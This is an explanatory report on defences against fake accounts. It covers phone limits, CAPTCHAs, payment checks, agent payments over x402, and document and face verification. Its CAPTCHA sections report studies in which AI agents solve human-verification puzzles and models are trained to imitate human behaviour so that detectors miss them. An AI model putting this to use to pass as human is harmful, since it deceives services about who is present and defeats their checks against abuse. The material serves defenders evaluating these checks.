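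Limits on accounts per number deal with a different weakness. Maleki and colleagues study what happens when one number can open several accounts, so that the abuser's cost per account falls below what the service expects. This matters for any defence against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has further costs of c, then g accounts cost

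K × ⌈g / m⌉ + g × c

where the brackets mean rounding up. Without sharing, the cost would be g × (K + c).

They apply this to the 2014 study's prices. A single-use code cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents and could support at least five accounts. Other costs came to about half a cent per account. Sixty accounts would cost $8.74 with separate codes, but $5.38 with SIM cards at the higher price and $2.02 at the lower. A service that assumed one number per account would overestimate the abuser's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. In the same data, 58% of the abusive accounts shared a number with at least four other accounts.

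If a SIM card costs 42 cents, a limit of three accounts per number makes buying a card no cheaper than buying codes, because both then cost 14 cents per account. If the card costs 14 cents, the limit has to be one. When Maleki and colleagues replaced the old code prices with the Cambridge averages, the necessary limit was one account per number in the United States and between one and four in Britain, depending on the price of the SIM. The SIM prices in that calculation are still more than a decade old, so the exact limits are less reliable than the method.

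In the model, such a limit costs an honest person with one account nothing, but it affects families who share a phone and people who keep separate accounts for work and home. NIST advises public-facing services not to stop several users from registering the same device, though it lets them cap the total. A limit of one would go against that advice. Many households could manage with a limit of four, but bulk buyers would then keep some of their saving. Raising the other costs of sign-up is worse for honest users. In the 42-cent case, raising them enough to reduce the overestimate to a factor of 1.2 would make a single account 2.3 times as expensive for everyone.

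Finally, the operator can delay some of a new account's privileges. The marketplace could let new buyers order at once but withhold the voucher until their first delivery arrives, and publish their reviews only after a month. This lowers r in the formula, because the abuser has to pay for every code before knowing which accounts will last. Honest newcomers also have to wait, and some will shop elsewhere. Software can leave an account idle for a month at almost no cost, so the delay helps mainly if the marketplace uses that time to look for accounts that share a phone number or an address.

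## Tests meant to tell people from software

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is meant to check whether a human is present at that moment. A phone code, by contrast, makes each new account cost money, whoever opens it. Services put CAPTCHAs in front of sign-up forms, logins and checkouts. Some newer defences use signals from the browser or device instead of a puzzle, while others just make each request use some computing time.

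### Visible puzzles

A puzzle tests whether the user can do something that its designers believe software does badly. The earliest puzzles showed distorted text. Once software could read it, designers turned to photographs, and later to small games in which the user rotates or matches objects.

Google's reCAPTCHA v2 is the most familiar photo test. According to *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026), the user clicks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google's risk system assesses the browser, its cookies and its browsing history. Users with a good reputation pass immediately. Others see a grid of images and must select every tile that contains, say, a bicycle. Google may show several grids in a row, and the session expires after about two minutes. When the user passes, the browser receives a token, which the website checks with Google before accepting the form.

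### Background scores

reCAPTCHA v3 normally shows no puzzle. Google gives each session a score between 0.0 (probably software) and 1.0 (probably human), and the website decides what to do with it. The default threshold is 0.5. A site can refuse anyone who scores lower, or ask them for a stronger check. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, examined the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major testing products on 35,786 of them. Two-thirds of those used v3. The true number of sites with a test must be higher, because most tests are on sign-up and login pages.

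The marketplace could set its own threshold using the costs from its earlier calculation. Suppose a low score leads to a document check that puts off 20% of genuine applicants, each worth $10, and that an abusive account costs $20. If the check stops every abuser and its own price is ignored, it costs an average of $2 per genuine applicant and saves $20 per abusive one. The check is then worth running when the chance of abuse is above 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9%. A score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 70% chance of abuse, and Google's scoring is opaque and can drift, so the marketplace would have to work out from its own records how often accounts with each score turned out to be abusive.

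Other systems look more closely at behaviour. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Browser details were of limited use for telling apart agents that shared a browser, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web-security company, caught only one. However, they trained and tested their classifier on the same seven agents, so the result shows only that a service can recognise agents it has already studied. They accept that future agents may behave more like people.

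### Proof-of-work and device attestation

Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the server accepts a request. The server sends a random value, and the browser looks for a number that, when combined with that value and put through a scrambling function called a hash, gives an output starting with a set number of zero bits, k. The browser can only find such a number by trial and error, which takes 2^k tries on average. The server checks the answer with a single hash and either passes or fails it.

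A browser can do this calculation whether a person or an agent controls it, so the test doesn't show whether a visitor is human. It only uses processor time, which costs little. With k = 20, a browser that makes a million tries a second needs about one second. If a rented processor core costs 5 cents an hour, a thousand of these calculations cost about 1.4 cents. Making them a hundred times harder would raise that to $1.40, but honest visitors would then wait more than a minute and a half, and longer on an old phone.

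Device attestation checks whether a device's hardware and software are genuine. The phone or computer produces a signed statement about its condition, and the service verifies the signature before deciding whether to accept the device. Ousat and colleagues recommend this approach, with Google's Play Integrity and Apple's DeviceCheck as examples, because it can tie trust to a device that an attacker can't easily copy. An agent operating a genuine phone could still pass, and a person with an unsupported device could fail. Attestation is most useful against bulk abuse, because phones cost far more than solved puzzles, but only if the service also limits how many accounts one device can open.

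### How well AI models solve the puzzles

In 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three leading models on reCAPTCHA v2, using Google's demonstration page. Each model operated a browser through Browser Use, an open-source framework, and its instructions allowed up to five puzzles per trial. In 75 trials in total, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. If each model had 25 trials, Claude passed one more than Gemini.

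The agents often lost count and tried more than five puzzles, so the researchers also counted all 388 attempts at individual images. Success rates depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

| Type of puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fixed photos | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Nine photos, with new ones replacing those clicked | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| One photo cut into sixteen squares | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

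GPT-5 did worst largely because it was slow, clicking and unclicking the same squares until time ran out. When new photos appeared, agents often mistook them for an error and tried to undo their earlier clicks. On the sixteen-square puzzles, agents struggled with objects that were partly hidden or crossed several squares, and nearly always selected squares that formed a perfect rectangle.

Newer results are mostly worse for defenders. Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using small, free models on an ordinary laptop. Their browsers had no history, so Google consistently showed them a puzzle. In offline tests, their best models had solved only 58% of the nine-photo puzzles and 43.5% of the sixteen-square ones. Retries probably account for much of the difference, since three independent attempts at 58% give a 93% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.42³). A service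 that allows several attempts is therefore much easier to get past than the single-puzzle success rate suggests.

Large general-purpose models can still fail at simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a powerful Anthropic model that couldn't decide which shape was the odd one out before the test expired. In *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), three commercial models solved between 49% and 69% of 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds, compared with 94% for two human annotators.

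But those puzzles are not necessarily safe. Zhang and colleagues raised a small open model's score from 11% to 72% by training it on similar puzzles. Simpler software can also succeed where a language model struggles. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (2026) reports on a test with ten image-rotation puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven, taking 67 seconds, while a short script using mathematics from the 1970s solved all ten in 0.006 seconds.

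Designers can respond with new kinds of puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models passed older logic puzzles 80–100% of the time. It introduced 27 new kinds that depend on things like motion, memory across several steps and precise dragging. People nearly always solved these, while the leading models of early 2026 solved them less than 10% of the time.

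Another response is to check how the user reached the answer. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues recorded agents' clicks and drags and rejected correct answers if those actions looked implausible. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on eight kinds of puzzle from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 45%. Four months later, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that better software around the same Gemini model raised its success rate on nine such puzzles from 42% to 77%. GPT-5.5 reached 80%. These checks were simplified versions of those in commercial products.

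### Same answers, different behaviour

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), a paper by researchers at Roundtable, examines this difference in behaviour more systematically. Its central idea is a "process Turing test", which compares how people and machines do a task instead of what they produce. The paper's 30 tasks, called CogCAPTCHA30, combine image CAPTCHAs with classic psychology experiments such as recalling digits, mentally rotating shapes and choosing between risky decks of cards.

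The researchers compared 97 people with 150 runs by AI agents. On the image grids, they measured the order of clicks, changes of direction and the tendency to select too many tiles. On the card task, their measures included how often a player stayed with a deck after winning or left it after losing.

A classifier that used only how well each participant did was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen agent gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the process measures, the AUC rose to 0.88. This is good evidence that people and agents behave differently, but the classifier would still score the person as more machine-like in about one pair in eight. A service that used it alone to decide who could have an account would make many mistakes.

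The paper also used three decision-making tasks to test whether models could learn to imitate people. Unmodified leading models passed as human in at most 20% of sessions. Models trained to match the measured features passed in 66% on average, and the best model passed in 90.5%. The average fell to 39% when the classifier used features left out of the training, and to 20% on a different task. A service using such a test would therefore need to keep the measured features secret and vary the tasks.

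The researchers doubt how far these results extend, because their human sample was small and came from a single pool, and the imitation experiments used only text-based tasks. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* adds that an imitator can optimise for any behaviour used for detection, so the gap holds only for current agents. Roundtable is building a product that detects people from their behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic about the method.

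### What a passed test shows

At most, a passed test is evidence that a human or a good imitation of one was present at the time. It does not show who will run the account later. Even if a test could tell people from software without error, a person could pass it at sign-up and hand the session to an agent a second later.

Some businesses already pay people to pass tests on behalf of software. Ousat and colleagues tried seven commercial services that solve tests using human workers, software or both, and all seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time. A person can also help software pass a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who asks her agent to buy a bicycle may solve the puzzle herself when the agent gets stuck, and the marketplace will then treat the agent's purchase as a human's.

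Checking throughout a visit makes this harder, because the person has to stay. The commercial services did much worse against the background scores of reCAPTCHA v3, passing 23% of the time on average, but those scores depend heavily on reputation. In the same study, agents scored 0.1 in new browsers and usually 0.7 or more in one with an established Google account and a history of ordinary use. An agent that works in its owner's browser may therefore look like its owner, which is acceptable when checking who is responsible but wrong when checking whether a person is present.

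These tests also can't be used to count people, since one person can pass many times. Proof of personhood is meant to address this, and signed identification lets honest agents state that they are software. A later section covers both.

### What the tests cost honest users

Ousat and colleagues, like Sivakorn and Gottlieb, say that puzzles drive legitimate users away, but neither paper gives a figure for the loss. The human results in *CaptchaArena* give a rough idea of how often people fail. If 6% of the marketplace's 95,000 genuine applicants failed their first puzzle, about 5,700 people would fail, more than the 5,000 abusers the puzzle was supposed to stop. Most would presumably get another try, and those research puzzles may be harder than a typical one. Even so, a service that counts every failure as a blocked bot will greatly overestimate how many bots its test blocks.

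CAPTCHAs burden people with disabilities more than other users. A Wikipedia article copied on iiab.live explains that screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, can't interpret a puzzle designed to be unreadable by machines. Rambler's *Устарела ли CAPTCHA в эпоху ИИ?* notes that some critics call CAPTCHAs discriminatory for this reason. An audio version helps some people, but abusers can choose it too if their software solves it more easily.

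Removing the puzzle doesn't necessarily solve this. Someone who uses voice control, or only a keyboard, may reach a button without moving a pointer across the page, as some of the agents in *FP-Agent* did. A detector trained on 56 undergraduates might well misclassify that person as software. This is an inference that the study didn't test. A service should check for this error before refusing anyone based on mouse movements.

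Background tests also need a lot of data. Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from the browser and 50 from behaviour, and Google's reputation system uses cookies and browsing history. People who clear their cookies to avoid tracking are therefore likely to look more suspicious. Most of this tracking depends on JavaScript, which visitors to some sites switch off. Help Net Security points out that those sites are left with puzzles like the one the script solved in 0.006 seconds.

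### The case for slowing attackers down

A test that doesn't stop every program can still discourage abuse that needs a huge number of attempts, each worth very little, by making it slower and more expensive. Services that solve these tests charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solved. At $1 per thousand, someone who had to pass a test for each of a million stolen passwords would pay $1,000 and might not earn it back.

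The argument is weaker for opening accounts. Even at $5 per thousand, a solved puzzle costs half a cent, about 2% of the price of a US phone code. An abuser who opens a thousand accounts to collect a $2 voucher on each would pay an extra $5 for the puzzles.

Harder puzzles can't raise this price very far, because abusers can hire people to solve any puzzle that honest customers can solve, and the cost of that labour sets a ceiling. Below that ceiling, the cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, so cutting the success rate from 100% to 50% doubles the cost, and cutting it to 2% multiplies it by fifty. Even the hardest puzzles in Ousat and colleagues' trial cost no more than about $3 per thousand attempts.

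Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, regarding even a 50% pass rate as a critical failure because a single success can expose sensitive data. This reasoning holds for pages where one visit can do harm, but a CAPTCHA is the wrong protection for those pages because a human thief would pass it.

Background scores have a different weakness. Once an agent has a browser with a good reputation, it can keep reusing that browser, and Ousat and colleagues found no measurable extra cost per attempt. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the agent already scores as well as genuine users. The marketplace could instead limit how much one browser or device can do, and use low scores only to decide whom to check further. An honest buyer with an unusual browser would then have to enter a code sent to their phone, but would not lose the account.

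## Payment as evidence of identity

Anyone who buys a bicycle on the marketplace has to pay for it, so the site receives card details even if it hasn't asked who the buyer is. Many services also ask for a card at sign-up, even for a free trial. A card seems more personal than a phone number, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. How much the service learns from that check depends on how it uses the payment.

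### Four payment checks

The simplest check is to charge the card. The marketplace's payment company sends the card details through a network such as Mastercard to the issuer, which is the bank or other company that provided the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money or credit, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. An approval shows that the card works and that whoever placed the order had its details. It doesn't normally confirm the name typed into the form, though some networks offer a separate name check.

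An address match adds a little evidence of identity. The service passes on the billing address the customer gave, and the issuer reports whether the house number and postcode match its records. This helps against a thief who has only the card number, but relatives know the address and stolen card records may include it. Honest customers who have just moved can fail the check, and issuers in many countries don't support it.

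The issuer can also check with the customer directly, usually through a system called 3-D Secure. The issuer asks her to approve the payment in her banking app or enter a code, then tells the merchant the result. This is the strongest of the card checks, because the issuer is testing something it has linked to its own customer. However, issuers let many familiar-looking payments through without a prompt, so an authenticated payment doesn't always mean that anyone responded. When a prompt does appear, answering it may be the only part of a purchase that an agent's owner has to do herself. If the agent can read her text messages, it might be able to enter a texted code without her.

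The last check uses a bank account instead of a card. The service sends the account a small deposit, and the applicant reports the amount. Temoshok and colleagues accept this at IAL1 as a way to verify that the applicant owns the account, and call for an amount that is hard to guess. With a single deposit of 1 to 99 cents, someone allowed three guesses has a 3% chance of guessing it. Two such deposits, reported in order, have 9,801 possible answers, which cuts the chance to about 0.03%.

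Like a texted code, the deposit is only one part of an IAL1 check. The service must also validate the bank account, for instance by checking the digital signature on a confirmation from the bank, and compare the applicant's details with reliable records. Without those steps, a correct answer shows only that the applicant could see the account's transactions, which a bookkeeper or an agent with read-only access could also do. NIST's accepted verification methods do not include an ordinary card charge.

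### Trust borrowed from a bank

Suppose Ana Ruiz buys the bicycle with her debit card. Her bank verified her identity when she opened the account, as the law required. (Gorelov points out in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that banks keep this duty when a customer's agent acts for her.) The bank sent her the card, she typed its number into a form, and the marketplace received an approval.

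Each step in a payment passes on less information about the customer. The card issuer knows the account holder's name, address and date of birth, while the marketplace gets a working card number and whatever name the buyer typed. The marketplace can infer that the issuer probably knows who holds the account, but it can't tell whether that person is the buyer, and the issuer normally won't disclose who its customer is.

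A service that follows NIST's guidelines also relies on the bank when it accepts a bank account as evidence of identity, but unlike a shop taking a card payment, it checks the applicant's details itself.

The borrowed trust also depends on the type of card.

| Card | Whom the issuer has usually identified | What can mislead the service |
|---|---|---|
| Personal card | The account holder | A relative or an agent may be using it |
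| Gift or other prepaid card | Sometimes nobody | The trail may end at the shop that sold it |
| Business card | The company and some of the people behind it | Any employee who has the details can pay |
| Virtual card | The holder of the underlying account | One holder can have many card numbers |
| Stolen card | The victim | The trail leads to the victim |

A service can often tell from a card number's first digits that the card is prepaid, and refuse it. This shuts out people who have no bank account and people who want to keep a purchase private. The service can also limit the number of accounts per card number, but virtual cards weaken that limit.

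The rightful owner of a stolen card may notice the charge and dispute it, which gives the defender an advantage that rented phone numbers do not. The issuer then usually takes the money back from the merchant, unless the issuer itself authenticated the payment, so the marketplace may learn that its check failed, but only weeks later. Owners are less likely to notice very small charges, and sign-up pages that make them can attract thieves testing which stolen cards still work.

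### A price and a trail

A charge can make each account more expensive, and it can create a record that links the account to a person. Either effect can occur without the other. If a service charges $1 to a user's personal card and refunds it the next day, she pays nothing, but her bank still has a record. If she pays a $1 fee with a gift card bought for cash, the account costs more, but the payment may not be traceable to her.

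A joining fee makes fake accounts less profitable, as the price of a phone code does. Someone who collects the marketplace's $2 voucher a thousand times makes $1,740 after paying for US codes. A $1 joining fee cuts that profit to $740, and a $2 fee leaves a loss of $260. But a $2 fee also cancels out the voucher for every honest buyer. The marketplace could credit the fee towards a first purchase, which would still deter fake reviewers who never buy anything, but voucher collectors would get their money back.

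If a seller disappears with a buyer's money, the marketplace can't simply ask the card issuer for his name. It usually has to involve the police or a court, who can require the issuer to identify the cardholder. That may be worthwhile for a large fraud, but hardly for a fake review. The account that receives a seller's payouts is probably better evidence of identity than the card he signed up with, because a thief wants the money to reach an account he can use. That account may still belong to somebody he has recruited, though.

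### Paid badges and joining fees

A blue badge on Twitter used to mean that the company had confirmed who ran an account. The network, now called X, began selling the badge with a subscription in November 2022. In December 2025, the European Commission ruled that the badge was misleading and fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

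*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) recounts that a US congressional committee released the Commission's decision, which the Commission had not published. The decision sets out preliminary findings in which the European Commission (2026) concluded that a badge meant only that an account had a verifiable phone number and credit card, and that X had not caught it impersonating anyone. The Commission estimated that X's reviewers spent an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application. X offered an optional check of identity documents, whereas Meta required government photo ID for its own paid badge.

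X wrote in its risk assessment that the badge was meant to show that a real human operates the account. A phone number and a payment card don't show this, because an agent's owner can supply both and have the agent write every post.

It is unclear whether the fee reduced the number of fake accounts. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that an $8 charge raises the cost of spam directly but is trivial for governments that run influence campaigns. At that price, a thousand badges cost $8,000 a month. The badge also makes an account more useful to a scammer, because X shows subscribers' replies more prominently and many users misunderstand what the badge means. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023), by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, found that more than half of the people surveyed thought it still required proof of identity. The study also found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies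 gained the badge more often after the change, but this doesn't show whether the overall number of fake accounts changed.

The change also weakened a signal researchers had used to find bots. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that verified status strongly separated bots from people in data from before 2022, with the two groups' averages 1.27 standard deviations apart. The researchers expect the gap to be smaller now, but had no current data to measure it.

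X has since changed the badge's label from "verified" to "premium" and is appealing the fine, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer group BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) still objected that the badge looked the same even though its meaning had changed. They also want X to change how its algorithm treats subscribers.

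X has also tried a much smaller fee. From October 2023, new users in New Zealand and the Philippines had to confirm a phone number and pay $1 a year before they could post or reply on its website. According to Fortune (2023), the company said the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver". The worldwide average price of an X phone code is 10 cents in the Cambridge index, so the fee would raise the first-year price of an account from 10 cents to $1.10. That could matter to a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but existing accounts were exempt. This is the best-known test of a joining fee, and X's help page still promises results "soon". X does not appear to have published any, so the fee's effect on fake accounts is not publicly known.

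### Wallets that nobody issues

A card has an issuer, even if the issuer knows little about who is using it, but a self-held cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need one. The wallet consists of a private key, which is in effect a very large random number, and an address that software calculates from the key. Any person or software agent can create a wallet in a fraction of a second without an identity check. Whoever has the key can spend the money at that address.

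Agents that pay this way mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value. One USDC, for example, is worth one dollar. The exchanges that convert stablecoins to bank money usually do check identity. Payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so an investigator can sometimes trace a wallet's money back to an exchange that has a customer's name on record. But that customer may have sent the money to someone else and may not control the wallet.

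The x402 protocol, developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare, builds stablecoin payments into ordinary web requests. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes how it works. A program requests data from a server, and the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The program repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

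The payment shows that someone with the right key agreed to pay. Hodge points out that the protocol's designers did not aim to establish who is responsible for a payment. No person has to approve it either, so there is no equivalent of a card issuer's prompt. This may be a reasonable trade-off for payments of a few cents because, as Visa notes, a fixed card fee would cost far more than the payment itself.

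### Counting payments by agents

Researchers can count x402 payments because they are recorded on public blockchains, but their totals differ widely. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, which covers Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a much smaller figure for Base. Visa commissioned its figures from the data company Artemis.

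| Source | What it counted | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Payments through listed facilitators on Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402 payments from May 2025 to 21 April 2026, after removing identified test payments and wash trades (sham payments) | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
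| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | USDC payments through 21 facilitators on Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |

Some of the variation comes from the dates and blockchains covered, and much of the rest from definitions. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other signed USDC transfer of its type. Ling and colleagues found $772.1 million of such transfers on Base, of which only $44.1 million passed through the 30 facilitators known to handle x402. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out at about 14 cents. Visa also reports about $25,000 in the first weeks of a newer system, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo.

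The totals in the table don't separate agents' payments from those of ordinary scripts, which can also use x402 and leave identical records. To estimate the agents' share, Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge then applied a loose test, which required a payer's payments to be small and varied in amount, and a strict test, which also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the money passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over about 16 months. Hodge concedes that the tests would miss an agent that keeps buying one service at one price.

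Ling and colleagues instead asked whether the money reached anyone independent of the payer. They classed 21% of payments as fictitious, because wallets paid themselves or the money circulated inside a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that the researchers could link. Independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount that reached named services from outside such groups, and $20.3 million, the amount the researchers could not prove to be fictitious. That range includes payments by scripts as well as agents.

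Their data also show that counting wallets is a poor way to count people. Nearly 492,000 wallets made payments on Base, but three operators accounted for more than half of the payments. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. The researchers don't claim that every group of wallets with a common funder has one controller, since a legitimate company may also fund its customers' wallets.

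Wallet payments can sometimes still be traced to whoever made them. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, nearly all in November 2025, and stopped within two seconds of each other. Their first money came from two large exchanges, which may well know who withdrew it.

A service that charges for every request may not mind how many wallets one customer has. But if it gives each new wallet a free trial, one person or program can keep claiming the trial without even paying to receive phone verification codes. World, a company that issues proof-of-personhood credentials, offers a way to attach such a credential to an agent that pays through x402, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*. The service could then limit free trials to one per person, but it would be relying on World's check, because the payment adds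 nothing to that check.

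## Checking documents and faces

A card payment gives the marketplace only weak evidence that some bank knows the payer. If the site wants to know who a seller is before it pays out any money, it has to check for itself. Suppose Ana Ruiz applies from home to sell there, and the site requires IAL2. She can either photograph her driving licence and add a bank account, or let her phone read the chip in her passport, which is enough by itself.

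A photograph of the passport would not be enough. Temoshok and colleagues downgrade a passport from superior to strong evidence if the service doesn't verify its digital signature, so Ruiz would need a second piece of evidence. The common commercial check that matches one photographed document to a selfie, like the $1.50 one mentioned earlier, therefore doesn't meet IAL2 on its own.

### The licence route, step by step

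Ruiz first photographs her licence inside the site's app. NIST requires the service to capture the picture during the session and to test whether a physical document is in front of the camera. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes identity standards, calls this test document liveness. The test makes old images, such as the identity photos that leaked from Discord's supplier, less useful to thieves.

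Software then checks the layout in the picture, looks for security features such as holograms, and compares the barcode data with the printed text. It has to catch both counterfeits and genuine documents that someone has altered. A phone camera is a poor tool for this. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on document fraud, notes that an examiner with the card in hand can use special lighting, feel raised print and study the material. A camera can pick up other clues, such as the interference pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen, but blur, bad light and image compression hide detail.

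The site then compares Ruiz's details with the issuing state's records. This catches a perfect-looking licence for an invented person, but not a forgery that uses a real person's correct details.

The selfie is used to check that the licence belongs to the applicant. Software reduces the faces in the selfie and the licence photo to two sets of numbers, scores how similar they are, and accepts the match if the score is above a fixed threshold. NIST allows the software to match no more than 1 impostor in 10,000 and to reject no more than 1 genuine person in 100.

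A printed photo of Ruiz would also match her licence, so the site needs a liveness check. Passive checks analyse the selfie itself, while active checks require an action such as blinking or turning her head. The site can verify the bank account with the small deposit described in the previous section.

Finally, the site sends its notice to a validated address. The notice must name the service, give the date of the check and explain how to dispute it. An impostor's account may already be open by the time the real Ruiz reads the notice and objects.

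### Why a signed chip is stronger

When a passport office issues a passport, it stores the holder's details and portrait on the chip and signs them with a private key. Ruiz's phone reads the chip by short-range radio. The service uses the issuer's public key to check the signature, then checks the key itself against a certificate it already trusts. If anyone has changed even one digit of the birth date, the signature check fails.

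A photo check estimates how likely a document is to be genuine, so a better printer or image generator can make a fake more convincing. Those tools don't help a forger who lacks the issuer's key get past a digital signature check, which either passes or fails. NIST also lets the service rely on the signed details without looking them up in official records.

The chip also helps with matching the selfie, because its portrait is a clean digital file. In the first round of US government tests described below, 55% of the errors in matching selfies to documents occurred when the software extracted the face from the picture of the document, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A portrait read from a chip should avoid most of those errors, although the tests didn't measure this.

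A valid signature doesn't show that the person holding the passport is its owner. A thief with Ruiz's passport can read the chip as easily as she can, so NIST still requires the service to check that the passport belongs to the applicant, usually by comparing faces. With a mobile driving licence, the holder has to unlock it on the phone, for instance with a PIN. NIST accepts this as verification, so the service may never see the holder's face. A later section covers the national digital wallets that hold such credentials.

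### Which step stops which fraud

Temoshok and colleagues list the main threats to identity proofing and the countermeasures to each. The last column of the table below adds what each countermeasure is likely to miss.

| Threat | Main countermeasures | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified evidence: a forged or altered document | Checks of security features or signatures; comparison with official records | A good forgery with a real person's details |
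| Synthetic identity: an invented person | Comparison with official records, including death records; comparison of the applicant's face with validated evidence | An invented person whose details have entered commercial databases |
| Stolen identity: someone else's real document or data | Face match, liveness check and notice to a validated address | A lookalike, or a relative who intercepts the letter |
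| Injected video: false images fed in past the camera | Checks on the camera and device; analysis of images for signs of forgery | A forgery of a kind the software hasn't learned to recognise |
| Social engineering: a real person tricked into taking part | Staff trained to notice distress or coercion; notice to a validated address; public warnings | A victim who believes the story |

Each check catches only some kinds of fraud. A man who puts his own photo on a forged licence will pass the selfie match and liveness check because the face is his, so only the document check can stop him. A thief with a genuine stolen licence will pass the document check but still has to get past the face checks. Multiplying the error rates of all the steps together would therefore understate how much fraud gets through.

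Synthetic identities are hard to catch because NIST lets services check details against commercial records as well as official ones. One of its own examples is a credit card opened under a false name to create a credit file. A service that then checks a database drawing on that file may conclude that the invented person is real. It should be harder to get false details into records held by the issuer of a licence or social security number, so those records offer better protection when the service can access them.

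A service can also catch a person who applies under several names by comparing each new applicant's face with those of everyone already enrolled. NIST allows this search to raise a false alarm for up to 1 applicant in 1,000, and requires a human to review each match before the service refuses anyone. With a million applicants, that means up to 1,000 false alarms, some of them caused by twins. The search also requires the service to keep everyone's face data, which makes a breach worse.

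Generated images and video threaten several steps at once, because the same tools can produce a document, a portrait and a matching moving face. NIST distinguishes presenting a fake to the camera from injecting one into the data sent from the camera to the service. Services must look for signs of a simulated camera or a tampered device, and analyse every image for signs of forgery. On video calls, staff must also ask for unpredictable movements, which generated video may render badly. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live capture and liveness checks are not enough to stop every attack of this kind.

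NIST sets numerical limits for errors in document checks, face matching and liveness checks, but none for software that detects forged media. It requires services to test that software and to tell the organisations that rely on them how often it misses a forgery, but those organisations have no official standard to compare the figure with.

### Measured errors in document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests at a laboratory in Maryland. In the first, it tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS did not publish detailed results for this round, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure as its limit.

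In the second round, in 2025, DHS tested seven systems on genuine cards and on fakes supplied with the help of its investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine cards. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* gives the threshold as 10%, the same as NIST's limit. Only one system, which Microblink itself sells, met every threshold and so would satisfy NIST on these results.

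Error rates differed greatly among the best systems. Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine cards, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.79% of fakes. Even a system that rejected more than 97% of genuine cards accepted more than 10% of fakes.

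These figures cover only examining the document itself. Comparing documents with the issuer's records would catch some of the fakes the software accepted. The fakes in the test may be better or worse than those a particular service sees, so the results are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting losses.

### Measured errors in face checks

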